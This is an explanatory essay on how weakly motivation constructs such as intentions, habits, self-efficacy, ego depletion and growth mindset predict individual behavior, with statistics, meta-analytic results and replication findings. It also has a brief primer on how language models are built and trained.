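# Why motivation science predicts individual behavior poorly, and what this means for predicting AI motivations

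## What does it mean to predict behavior from motivation?

Motivation is what starts a person's behavior and directs it toward one thing instead of another. It includes hunger and thirst as well as ambition, curiosity and the wish to belong. Psychologists have studied it for about a century, partly to understand why people act and partly to forecast what they will do, such as whether a student will keep studying or a patient will take the prescribed pills. Their forecasts for individual people have mostly been weak. People who build and use AI systems now face a similar problem, because they would like to know in advance what a system will try to do. How relevant the research on people is to this problem depends on the meaning of "predict", which can refer to several quite different tasks.

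### What the main theories predict

A theory of motivation usually explains why people start and direct their behavior by naming an inner cause, called a motivation construct. One example is the need for competence, which is the wish to feel effective and to master things. Psychologists disagree about whether these constructs are causes or only names for patterns in behavior, but researchers can test each theory's predictions either way.

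*A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci) traces the field from early ideas about instinct to the present. In Clark Hull's 1943 drive theory, the needs to eat, drink, have sex and avoid pain create states of arousal called drives, and animals and people repeat behavior that reduced a drive before. The theory did not explain some behavior, such as that of the rats Henry Nissen had observed in 1930, which crossed an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze even though crossing brought them no food and should have raised their arousal. Later theorists gave more weight to beliefs and psychological needs.

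Expectancy-value theory predicts effort from how likely a person thinks success is and how much the task matters to them. A student who expects to do well in mathematics and cares about it should work harder at it and get better grades. The achievement motive, popularized by David McClelland and his colleagues, is a lasting concern with meeting a high standard of excellence. People who have it strongly should seek out challenging tasks and persist at them. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence and close ties to others. It predicts that people persist longer and perform better when their surroundings support those needs, and that rewards they experience as controlling will weaken their interest in an activity they already enjoy.

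The theory of planned behavior makes the most specific forecasts. *The Theory of Planned Behavior* (Bosnjak, Ajzen and Schmidt, 2020), a summary co-written by the theory's originator, Icek Ajzen, counted more than 4,200 papers that had used it. According to the theory, a person's attitude toward a behavior, the social pressure they feel, and their sense of being able to do it together shape an intention, meaning a stated decision to perform that behavior. People should then carry out their intentions when the chance comes, provided they actually have control over the behavior.

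### Four targets of prediction

One could try to predict whether a first-year university student will study this evening, which is a single act, or how many hours a week she will study over the whole term, which is one person's average over many occasions. One could also try to predict the average for her entire class, or the effect of an intervention, such as how much more the students would study if their teacher let them choose their own topics.

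These targets differ a great deal in difficulty. Whether a student studies tonight depends on accidents such as a headache, a friend's phone call or a moved deadline. Over sixty evenings many of these accidents cancel out, so her average is steadier than any one evening. Across two hundred students, the differences among people cancel out too, and a forecaster can come close on the class average while being badly wrong about most of the students. An intervention effect is a different kind of quantity because it compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. An experimenter can show that letting students choose topics adds an hour of study a week on average and still have no idea how long any given student will study. Success with one target is therefore weak evidence of success with another, and much confusion about whether motivation "predicts behavior" comes from treating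 different targets as the same.

Prediction also differs from explanation. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) define explaining behavior as accurately describing its causes, and predicting it as forecasting behavior that nobody has yet observed. The number of hours a student studied last term may forecast this term's hours better than any questionnaire about her needs, without revealing why she studies. And a real cause may forecast very little if it is one of a hundred. Yarkoni and Westfall also stress that a simple model that is wrong about the mind can forecast better than a complicated one that is closer to the truth, because researchers must estimate every part of the complicated model from limited data, and the errors add up. Psychologists often write that one thing "predicts" another when they mean only that the two went together in data they already had.

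### How to measure the accuracy of a prediction

The usual measure of how closely two things go together is the correlation, written r. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Suppose researchers give students a questionnaire on the need for competence, record how long they study, and find that r is 0.45. If a student scores one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average on the questionnaire, the best guess is that their study time is 0.45 standard deviations above average.

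Squaring the correlation gives the variance explained, or R², which is the share of the differences in an outcome that a predictor accounts for. With several predictors in one regression (a formula that adds up their weighted scores), R² is 1 minus the variance of the prediction errors divided by the variance of the outcome. An r of 0.45 corresponds to an R² of about 0.20, or 20% of the variance. In practice, this is less than a fifth of the way to perfect prediction, because variance is in squared units, here squared hours, while people plan their weeks in hours.

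*On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction* (Piaget-Rossel and Rousson, 2024) recommends measuring, in ordinary units, how much knowing the predictor narrows the range within which a person's outcome will probably fall, compared with knowing nothing about the person. The range shrinks by a proportion of 1 − √(1 − r²), as does the typical size of the error. *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction* (Kennaway, 1998) gives a measure for the cruder task of guessing whether someone falls above or below average. If one always guesses that a person who is above average on the predictor is also above average on the outcome, the share of correct guesses is arccos(−r)/π, with the arccosine in radians. Both results assume that scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, in which the average and the median coincide.

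The table applies the two formulas to students who study 12 hours a week on average, with a standard deviation of 4 hours. For a student who scores one standard deviation above average on the questionnaire, the last column gives the range that would contain their actual weekly study hours 95% of the time.

| Correlation (r) | Variance explained (R²) | Fall in typical error | Correct guesses, above or below the median | 95% range for the high-scoring student |
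|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 4 to 20 hours |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 53% | 5 to 20 hours |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 3% | 58% | 5 to 21 hours |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 11% | 65% | 7 to 21 hours |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 56% | 86% | 12 to 19 hours |

At a correlation of 0.45, the questionnaire raises the best guess from 12 hours to nearly 14, but the student could easily study 8 hours or 20. Even at 0.90, one in seven guesses about whether a student is above or below the median is wrong. Kennaway calculates that being right 95% of the time would take a correlation of about 0.99. Guessing only about people with extreme scores helps little, because at a correlation of 0.5, fewer than five people in a thousand score far enough from the average for a guess about them to reach 95% confidence.

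Correlations in psychology are rarely close to that high. Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, puts most of them at 0.30 or below. A typical example is the correlation of about 0.25 between job performance and conscientiousness (the tendency to be orderly and dependable). Only 44% of applicants in the top third for conscientiousness are also in the top third for performance, compared with 33% of applicants picked at random. An employer learns almost nothing from knowing that an applicant is in the middle third for conscientiousness, because such applicants are about equally likely to perform well, badly or in between.

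Small correlations can still be useful for predicting outcomes across a very large group. Mõttus imagines a health program for a million people low in conscientiousness, and supposes that conscientiousness causes better health, with a correlation of only 0.05. If the program raised a tenth of those people to a medium level of the trait, nearly 2,000 of them would move out of the bottom third for health. A health ministry might well pay for that, but a doctor could not use the same correlation to tell an individual patient anything useful.

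All of these figures depend on knowing the true correlation, but researchers have to estimate it from a sample. The estimate tends to be too high because of overfitting, which means that the fitted formula picks up accidents of the sample as well as real patterns. In an extreme case from Yarkoni and Westfall, with 50 people and 20 weak predictors, the formula appears to explain 45% of the variance in the sample it was fitted to. The true figure for the population is 7%, and the formula explains only 2% when applied to new people. With 200 people and five stronger predictors, the problem nearly disappears, and the figure falls only from 32% to 30%.

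The remedy is to test the model on holdout data, which are cases set aside for testing and kept from the people who build the model. A researcher might fit the study-time formula on 800 students, freeze it, and then score its forecasts for 200 others. R² on holdout data can fall below zero, which means the formula did worse than guessing the average for everybody. If all 1,000 students attend one university, though, good results on the 200 don't show how well the formula would do elsewhere, or ten years later.

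### Differences among people and changes within one person

The correlations so far have been between-person, meaning that they compare different people, often at a single moment. A within-person correlation follows one person over time and can show, for example, whether a student studies longer in the weeks when she feels more competent. The two can have opposite signs, as in the standard example of typing, which *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* credits to the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. Across people, fast typists make fewer errors, because practice has made them both quick and accurate. Yet any one typist makes more errors when speeding up. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* uses the example to warn against inferring differences among people from an experiment. People make more errors when forced to type faster, but this does not mean that fast typists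 make more errors than slow ones. Nor does the accuracy of the fastest typists imply that a slow typist will make fewer errors by hurrying.

A process is ergodic when statistics taken across people also describe one person over time. This requires, among other things, that the same relations hold for everyone, which there is often no reason to expect. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (Lundh, 2023) discusses a correlation of 0.34 between marital conflict and antisocial behavior. The conflict might lead to the behavior, the behavior might lead to the conflict, or something else might produce both. Researchers tend to ask which explanation is right, but different explanations may hold in different families, and in some families none may hold. The correlation of 0.34 would then combine these different cases without describing any particular family.

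Motivation research relies heavily on comparisons among people. *Emotions and motivation in mathematics education* describes that field as dominated by such comparisons, in both experiments and surveys, and argues that they are a poor guide to what happens inside one learner. Comparing people takes less work, since one questionnaire per person is enough, whereas a within-person study may need dozens of measurements from each participant. A between-person correlation can help forecast which of two students will study more, but it cannot by itself show what would happen if one of them came to feel more competent.

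### Language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise these questions most directly. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function made of many simple connected units. It first learns to predict text, then is trained further to act as an assistant or as an agent that carries out tasks. Its architecture is its fixed design, which sets how many layers of units it has, how they connect, and what calculation each performs. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that design, often billions of them. Training shows the network examples or scores its attempts, and repeatedly changes each weight slightly in whatever direction improves the result. This is the same kind of operation as fitting the study-time formula, on a vastly larger scale, and two networks with the same architecture can behave very differently after different training. When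 a user types a message, the network combines it with the weights to compute a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, which exist only for that input. Researchers call the weights and activations together the model's internals. The network uses the last activations to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

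## How much of people's behavior do intentions and motives explain?

People's intentions explain about a fifth of the differences in what they later do, and most of the other motivation constructs that researchers have compared with intentions explain less. Intentions and attitudes have the largest body of evidence among the conscious influences on behavior, according to *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025). Much of that evidence comes from tests of the theory of planned behavior.

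### How the theory of planned behavior works

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the research and concluded that attitudes probably do not predict behavior. Armitage and Christian recount in *From Attitudes to Behaviour* that such doubts led researchers to add intention as a step between attitude and behavior. Ajzen later added a person's sense of control, which gave the theory of planned behavior its present form.

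Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, lay out the steps. Take a student who is deciding whether to study for two hours every weekday evening next month. The theory starts from her beliefs about what studying will bring. Each belief affects her attitude in proportion to how strongly she holds it (b) and how much she values the outcome (e), so her attitude depends on a sum:

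attitude ∝ b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + b₃e₃ + …

Suppose she is certain that studying will raise her grades (a strength of 3 out of 3) and values better grades at +2. She also thinks it fairly likely (2 out of 3) that she will see less of her friends, which she values at −2. The sum is (3 × 2) + (2 × −2) = 2, a mildly favorable attitude.

Her subjective norm, the social pressure she feels, similarly depends on how much she thinks her parents, friends and teachers would approve, and on how much she wants to go along with each of them. Her perceived behavioral control, her sense of how easy or hard the studying will be, depends on whatever might help or get in the way, such as a quiet room or an evening job.

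How much attitude, norm and perceived control each contribute to her intention varies from one behavior to another. Perceived control also matters when she comes to act. If nothing stands in her way, her intention alone should predict whether she studies. If her employer keeps changing her shifts, her intention should predict her behavior less well, and her sense of control should improve the forecast because it reflects the obstacles, but only if she judges them correctly. Armitage and Conner doubt that people usually do, and they quote Ajzen's remark that when perceived control is inaccurate, "all kinds of possibilities open up."

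### How well intentions predict behavior

In a typical test of the theory of planned behavior, researchers ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I intend to exercise at least five times a week," and some weeks later find out what they did. Armitage and Conner combined 185 such tests published up to the end of 1997 and found that the theory predicted people's stated intentions better than their behavior. Attitude, norm and perceived control explained 39% of the variance in intentions. Intention and perceived control explained 27% of the variance in behavior, with perceived control adding only about two percentage points beyond intention.

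More recent reviews give similar results. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report that intentions explain 18 to 23% of the variance in behavior, with physical activity near the bottom of that range. Their 2025 review pools six meta-analyses (studies that combine results from many earlier studies) and finds an average correlation of 0.42 between intention and later behavior across 465 tests. For exercise, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 in 92 studies with 47,548 participants. The average has changed little in about 25 years, but individual studies vary widely. Yang and colleagues cite some exercise studies with correlations below 0.1 and others with correlations above 0.7.

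A correlation of 0.42 lets a forecaster guess correctly 64% of the time whether someone will do more or less of a behavior than the median person, according to Kennaway's formula. The same correlation reduces the typical forecast error by about 9%.

Even these figures may be too high, because most studies rely on people's own reports of what they did. Someone who told a researcher that she intended to exercise may later report that she did, even if she didn't. Armitage and Conner found that intention and perceived control explained 31% of the variance in self-reported behavior but only 20% when researchers observed the behavior or took it from records. A 2011 meta-analysis cited by Conner and Norman found a steeper drop for physical activity, from 26% to 12%. Armitage and Conner also describe a 1988 study of tax evasion, in which taxpayers' attitudes and perceived social pressure correlated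 with the evasion they admitted to but not with the evasion in official documents, even though the researchers had taken great care to keep the answers anonymous.

Defenders of the theory reply that many studies did not test it fairly. Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that a measure of intention must match the measure of behavior in its target, action, context and time. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the cross-section*, complain that researchers often ask about a general commitment to regular exercise and then count minutes of vigorous activity. Conner and Norman give the example of a study that asks whether people intend to meet an official guideline, such as five sessions a week, and then scores the total energy they spend. A person could meet the guideline as intended and still score low. This objection has some force against the 12% figure, since a motion sensor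 also picks up walking to the bus, which people did not have in mind when they said they intended to exercise. It is unclear how much of the fall from 26% to 12% comes from mismatched measures and how much from flattering self-reports. Random measurement error seems to matter less, since correcting for it raised the correlation between intention and behavior only from 0.40 to 0.43 in the same 2011 meta-analysis.

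Asking people for a forecast ("How likely is it that you will exercise?") may predict behavior better than asking for an intention, because people can allow for obstacles and rival plans in a forecast. A 1988 meta-analysis by Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw found that forecasts correlated more strongly with behavior (0.57) than intentions did (0.49). But Armitage and Conner found no such advantage once they included perceived control, which suggests that the forecasts had mostly added information about obstacles.

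### The people who intend to act and do not

The intention-behavior gap is the mismatch between what people intend and what they then do. Researchers measure it in two ways, and the results look very different. One measure is the unexplained variance, 1 − R², which comes to about 80%. The other sorts people into four groups and asks what share of those who intended to act failed to do so:

gap = unsuccessful intenders ÷ (successful intenders + unsuccessful intenders)

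Rhodes and de Bruijn applied this measure to exercise in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (2013), which combined ten studies with 3,899 participants in total. They counted people as active if they exercised as much as public health guidelines recommend.

| | Exercised enough | Did not exercise enough |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to | 42% (successful intenders) | 36% (unsuccessful intenders) |
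| Did not intend to | 2% (disinclined actors) | 21% (abstainers) |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The gap is 36 ÷ (42 + 36), or 46%. It was 48% in a 2023 update of the analysis with 29,600 participants.

Intentions predict inaction better than action. More than 90% of the people who did not intend to exercise didn't, but only about half of those who intended to exercise did. Guessing that everybody will do as they intend is right about 63% of the time, compared with 57% for ignoring intentions and guessing that nobody will exercise enough. The correlation between intending and exercising in this table is 0.38, close to the averages from studies that use finer scales, so the 80% and the 46% express roughly the same weak relationship in different units. Both figures come from comparing people with each other, not from following one person over time.

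Some intentions predict behavior much better than others. In a 2007 study by Conner and Godin, the correlation between intention and behavior was 0.60 for people whose intentions had stayed stable over time and 0.27 for people whose intentions had shifted, so intention explained 36% of the variance in behavior in the first group and 7% in the second. Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022), in *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, reviewed many factors that might strengthen or weaken the link for exercise. Stability was the most consistent, with an effect in 10 of 13 tests. Commitment to the goal and a lack of competing goals also strengthened the link. Strong intentions, which people feel certain about and consider important, predict behavior better too. A 2023 study of eight precautions against Covid-19 suggests this is because people with strong intentions changed their minds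 less, gave the behavior higher priority and had fewer goals that conflicted with it.

Ajzen and Fishbein made stability a condition of their predictions, so it is fair to say that failing to predict behavior from abandoned intentions doesn't count against their theory. But this condition only partly helps a forecaster, who has to measure intentions at least twice to find out which are stable, then assume that those will remain so. Even among people with stable intentions, nearly two-thirds of the variance in behavior remains unexplained.

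Several studies have found a weaker link between health intentions and behavior among people in more deprived circumstances. Conner and Norman suggest that the same goal is harder to reach for someone with less time, money and opportunity. Such a person may be as motivated to exercise as a richer neighbor and still exercise less.

### What happens when experimenters change intentions

A correlation between intention and behavior does not show that intentions cause behavior. A student who studied hard last term will probably both intend to study hard this term and do so, even if forming the intention makes no difference. More generally, Sheeran and Webb point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that how well a factor predicts behavior in correlational studies does not measure how much behavior would change if someone altered that factor.

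Experiments come closer to answering that question. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment meant to strengthen their intentions or to a comparison group, then compare what the two groups do. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their past habits, personalities and circumstances, so these cannot explain a difference in behavior. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran combined 47 experiments in which the treatment did change intentions. They measured effects with d, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Intentions rose by 0.66 and behavior changed by 0.36. An effect of 0.36 means that the average person in the treatment group did more of the behavior than about 64% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. Rhodes and Dickau analyzed 11 experiments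 on exercise alone and found that intentions rose by 0.45 and activity by only 0.15.

Conner and Norman's 2022 review converts these effects on behavior into correlations of 0.08 to 0.18 and compares them with the 0.40 to 0.48 from correlational studies. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the experimental correlations relate behavior to whether a person received the treatment, and the treatments shifted intentions by well under one standard deviation. A fairer comparison divides the change in behavior by the change in intention, which gives about 0.55 (0.36 ÷ 0.66) in Webb and Sheeran's experiments and 0.33 in the exercise experiments. The correlational studies imply a ratio of 0.40 to 0.48, so by this measure the causal effect of intentions could be about as large as the correlation suggests.

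But treatments can also change behavior in other ways, such as teaching a skill or raising people's confidence. Webb and Sheeran looked at 15 more experiments in which the treatment hardly changed intentions (0.07), and behavior still changed by 0.20. If the successful treatments had a similar effect on behavior that didn't come through intentions, the extra 0.59 of change in intention would account for only 0.16 of the change in behavior, a ratio of about 0.27. This calculation is rough because the two sets of experiments differed in other ways. It suggests that intentions do cause behavior, but perhaps little more than half as strongly as the correlations imply.

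A trial on binge drinking by Norman and colleagues (2018) found such an effect. About a month before starting university in the UK, some students received persuasive messages based on the theory of planned behavior and others did not. Over their first six months at university, those who received the messages reported drinking less and binge drinking less often, and weaker intentions to binge drink accounted for part of the difference. In the experiments Webb and Sheeran reviewed, effects on behavior were larger when people had more control over the behavior, and smaller when habit was likely to govern it or when researchers followed people for more than about 11 weeks. Unlike the correlational studies, the experiments tended to find larger effects with objective measures than with self-reports, so the results are unlikely to come from people giving flattering reports of their own behavior.

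Defenders point out that modest effects can still be useful. *How Effective are Behavior Change Interventions* combined 123 interventions based on the theory of planned behavior and found an average effect on behavior of 0.50. Conner and Norman argue that such effects should be judged against the alternatives, and cite evidence that nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented, may have no effect on behavior. This is a good argument for using the theory to design health programs, but weaker evidence that the theory has the causes right. The same interventions changed intentions by only about 0.34 on average, less than they changed behavior. If they had worked purely by changing intentions, behavior should have changed less than intentions did.

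### Confidence, expected benefits and enjoyment

Other theories emphasize different motivation constructs, and we can compare how well some of these predict behavior with how well intentions do. Self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can carry out a particular behavior, resembles the need for competence in self-determination theory but concerns a single task. Armitage and Conner combined 13 tests and found a correlation of 0.35 between self-efficacy and later behavior, which is about 12% of the variance. The outcomes were a mixture of self-reports and more objective measures. Most of what self-efficacy explains overlaps with intention, since people seldom intend to do what they believe they cannot do, and it adds only about 2% of the variance once intention is accounted for. Perceived control in the narrow sense, the belief that the behavior is up to oneself, predicts behavior less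 well than self-efficacy, with a correlation of 0.18.

In the theory of planned behavior, people's attitudes toward a behavior depend on what they expect to gain from it and how much they would value that. Expectancy-value theory uses the same idea, so research on attitudes offers one test of it. The summed beliefs and values correlate at 0.50 with people's overall attitudes. Attitudes in turn correlate at 0.30 with later behavior across 426 tests in Conner and Norman's 2025 review, which means they explain 9% of the variance. Knowing what someone expects and values is thus a fairly weak basis for predicting what they will do.

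Judgments that a behavior is pleasant or interesting correlate with doing it at 0.30, compared with 0.19 for judgments that it is healthy or worthwhile. Researchers have also found that intentions predict behavior better when they rest more on people's own feelings about an activity than on social pressure. We would expect this pattern from self-determination theory, which emphasizes autonomy, but the evidence is indirect because these studies measured enjoyment and not the three needs central to the theory.

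Exercise experiments aimed at enjoyment have raised activity more than those aimed at intentions. In a 2019 meta-analysis by Rhodes and colleagues, treatments improved people's feelings about physical activity by 0.43 standard deviations, and in the 14 studies that also measured activity, it rose by 0.38. Treatments that improved feelings more also tended to raise activity more. The experiments aimed at intentions raised activity by only 0.15, though that figure comes from an analysis of different studies.

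Expected regret also seems to matter. Sandberg and Conner (2009) asked women how much they would regret missing a cervical screening appointment, then compared their intentions with attendance records. Intentions predicted attendance better among women who had answered the regret question, but only if it came before the question about intention. The women apparently had to think about regret while deciding whether to go.

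### Habit and past behavior

A forecaster with only one question might do better to ask people what they did last month than what they intend to do next month. *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior* (Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023) combined 267 studies with 107,813 participants, covering behaviors from diet and exercise to travel and phone use. Most of the studies measured habit by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "Behavior X is something I do automatically." Each standardized coefficient in the table is the difference in behavior, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in a predictor when the other predictors stay the same.

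| Predictor | Without past behavior | With past behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Habit | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Past behavior | not included | 0.33 |
| Variance explained | 18% | 24% |

Past behavior predicts what people do better than either intention or habit, and both look weaker once it is included. In Conner and Norman's 2025 review, controlling for past behavior similarly lowers the correlation with behavior from 0.42 to 0.22 for intention and from 0.30 to 0.14 for attitude. Much of the apparent predictive power of intentions therefore comes from people intending to keep doing what they already do. Even with intention, habit and past behavior combined, Hagger and colleagues explained only a quarter of the variance in behavior.

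Conner and Norman caution that this comparison may be unfair to motives. Researchers usually ask about past and later behavior with similar questions, and answers to similar questions tend to agree partly because of the format. Hagger and colleagues also had only 19 studies that measured behavior objectively instead of relying on self-reports. In those studies, the coefficient for intention was 0.18, compared with 0.29 for self-reported behavior, while the coefficient for habit was about 0.23 for both. Habit therefore seems to predict objectively measured behavior at least as well as intention does.

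Past behavior is also a poor explanation, even when it predicts well. Ajzen has argued that whatever caused a behavior before may still be at work, so a record of past behavior reflects all of those causes, including motives that nobody measured. In Hagger and colleagues' analysis, about an eighth of the total effect of past behavior ran through habit and a fifth through intention, leaving two-thirds unexplained.

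Experience with a behavior changes how well intentions predict it. Some practice makes beginners' intentions more predictive, perhaps because they learn what they are committing themselves to. With a great deal of practice, the behavior becomes automatic and intentions predict it less well. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Ouellette and Wood found that past behavior was a better predictor than intentions for things people do often and in the same setting, such as attending class. Intentions did relatively better for occasional acts, such as giving blood.

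Hagger and colleagues could confirm only half of this pattern. Habit did predict behavior better where people had more opportunity to form one, with a coefficient of 0.26 compared with 0.18 where they had less. Intention should have predicted it less well where opportunity was greater, but its coefficient was about 0.30 in both cases. One possible reason is that almost any group of participants includes some people who have formed the habit and others who still decide each time, and averaging across the group obscures the difference.

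## Which findings about motivation held up when retested?

About half of published findings in the social and behavioral sciences hold up when researchers retest them, and the retests usually find much smaller effects. The broadest evidence comes from SCORE, a project funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. It covered business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, so its results are not specific to motivation research.

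*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the project's replications, which tested published claims using data the original researchers had not used. Some teams collected new data, and others found existing data. They completed retests of 274 claims from 164 papers, sampled from those published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. A replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time) with the same pattern as the original. By this standard, 49% of the papers replicated, both overall and among the 58 psychology papers. Across 13 standards, the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest figure comes from pooling the original data with the new data, so it is not an independent test of the original result.

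The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the variance explained fell from about 6% to 1%. With a correlation of 0.10, guesses about whether a person is above or below the median are barely better than a coin toss.

Tyner and colleagues expected some decline because they retested only positive results. Statistically significant results are often partly due to luck, which is unlikely to repeat. Even a well-designed replication can also miss a real effect by chance, but this can explain only a small part of the failures, because the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Choosing only positive results didn't exclude much, since about 90% of the results in a subsample of the papers were significant, presumably because journals favor such results. Some replications may also have differed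 from the originals in ways that mattered. A 2009 study of American political behavior might have used Barack Obama as an example, and it is not obvious whom a replication should use today.

### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In the best-known experiment, which Roy Baumeister and his colleagues published in 1998, hungry students sat in front of chocolate cookies and radishes. Those who had to eat only the radishes then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for those who could eat the cookies. A 2010 meta-analysis of such experiments found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations.

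In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same depletion experiment on 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, another prominent supporter of the theory, criticized the study's methods, and a common complaint was that its tasks were unusual for depletion research. Vohs then led a retest that addressed this complaint, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). Experts on depletion proposed suitable tasks, and the participating laboratories rated them. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, and independent statisticians analyzed the results before the two lead researchers could see the data.

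The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people with one of two procedures. In 20 laboratories, people crossed out every letter "e" on a page. On a second page, half of them continued doing this, while the other half had to override the habit and follow a rule about nearby vowels. Everyone then tried to trace three figures without lifting the pen or going over a line twice, which was impossible for two of them. The researchers measured how long people persisted and how many attempts they made. In the other 16 laboratories, people wrote a story about a recent trip, and half of them had to avoid any word containing an "a" or an "n." They then answered questions that required careful estimation, such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon.

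The depletion effect was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Overly easy tasks are unlikely to explain this result, because people in the depletion groups rated the first task 1.64 standard deviations more effortful than the control groups did. However, they reported feeling only slightly more tired (0.24). Vohs and colleagues had excluded 30% of the participants under preset rules, for reasons such as using a phone or making too many errors. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant but still only 0.08.

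A longer first task seems to work better at producing ego depletion. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task in which they had to look away from sudden signals on a screen. They then did a second task that required responding to some signals and holding back on others. Across 14 samples with 2,078 people, the effect size was 0.31 to 0.35 and varied little between samples.

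Supporters and critics of the theory disagree about what this result means. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that Baumeister co-wrote, had already called the effect's replicability well established and recommended longer and stronger tasks. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist whose laboratory took part in the 2021 test, accepts the new result but argues in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that it shows ordinary mental fatigue. The original theory held that a few minutes of self-control would use up a special resource. More than a century of research on fatigue has found effects mainly after hours of work, and the leading theories of fatigue hold that tired people become less willing to make an effort, not less able. Inzlicht concludes that researchers need to start again on most of the 1,000 or more existing studies of ego depletion, because those studies used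 brief tasks.

Inzlicht has the stronger argument about the original claim. If it takes half an hour of hard work to produce a moderate effect, then knowing that someone resisted a cookie barely helps a forecaster predict how long they will persist at a puzzle. Even the fatigue effect may depend on the tasks, since *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025) reports an experiment in which performance did not decline over time the way the theory predicts.

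Some researchers had hoped to rescue the original effect by identifying who is prone to it. A 2010 study reported that only people who believe willpower is limited become depleted. That would help predict individual behavior, but Vohs and colleagues found no such difference. Miyake and Carruth (2023), in *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset*, judge the existing evidence for such a difference to be "weak at best."

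### Growth mindset

A growth mindset is the belief that people can develop their intelligence. According to the psychologist Carol Dweck and her colleagues, students who believe this seek out harder work and persist after setbacks, while students who think intelligence is fixed avoid challenges that might make them look stupid. If they are right, teaching students a growth mindset should raise their grades.

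*A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement* (Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues, 2019) reports the strongest evidence in favor of growth mindset interventions. The trial included about 12,490 ninth-grade students (aged 14 to 15) in 65 public schools that closely matched American public high schools as a whole. Students completed two online sessions of about 25 minutes each. The treatment group learned that the brain grows stronger with hard work, as a muscle does, and wrote advice for a future student who was struggling. The comparison group learned about the brain without any message about intelligence. As in the 2021 ego depletion test, the researchers published their analysis plan in advance, and outside companies collected and processed the data.

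Yeager and colleagues had predicted that the program would help students whose grades were in the lower half at their school. Those students' average grade rose by 0.10 points on a four-point scale, or 0.11 standard deviations, and the share with an average below 2.0 (a D or an F) fell from 46% to 41%. The gain was larger, up to 0.18 points, in low- and medium-achieving schools where other students tended to choose challenging work. These changes are small, but Yeager and colleagues point out that few secondary-school programs produce gains above 0.20 standard deviations, and that most of those cost far more and take many hours of class time.

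Two meta-analyses then reached opposite conclusions, and the same journal published them 21 days apart, according to The Hechinger Report's *Does growth mindset matter*. Jeni Burnette and her colleagues concluded that the programs work for the students most likely to need them. The average effect on academic performance was 0.14 for these groups when schools carried out the program properly, and 0.04 for other students. According to *Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries*, their estimated range for a future program's effect was −0.08 to 0.35, so a school could not be sure of a benefit.

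Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022) found that growth mindset programs had an average effect of 0.05, which was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for journals' preference for positive results. The effect was 0.02 in the six studies they rated highest for quality, which included 13,571 students. They attribute the apparent benefits to poor study design, reporting flaws and bias. Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*, reply that researchers should ask where and for whom the effects are larger, rather than whether the programs work. Yeager co-wrote this reply, so it is partly a defense of his own work.

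The estimates differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. If a program raises the grades of the weaker half of students by 0.11 standard deviations and does nothing for the rest, the average effect across all students is about 0.05. The disagreement is mostly about whether the larger effects in particular groups are real or appeared by chance because researchers checked many groups.

Recent trials support skeptics of growth mindset programs. Foliano, Hoskins and Rolfe (2026) tested an eight-week program in 100 English schools, taught by teachers to pupils in their last year of primary school. Pupils' belief that they could develop their intelligence rose by 0.417 standard deviations, and their interest in learning for its own sake rose by 0.127. Their test scores did not change, even among children from poorer families, whom supporters would expect to benefit. Alam, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic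 (2026), in *The (Lack of) Efficacy of Social Belonging and Growth Mindset Interventions*, found no effect on grades in experiments with nearly 12,000 Canadian university students. They also used machine learning to search for subgroups that benefited and found no meaningful differences.

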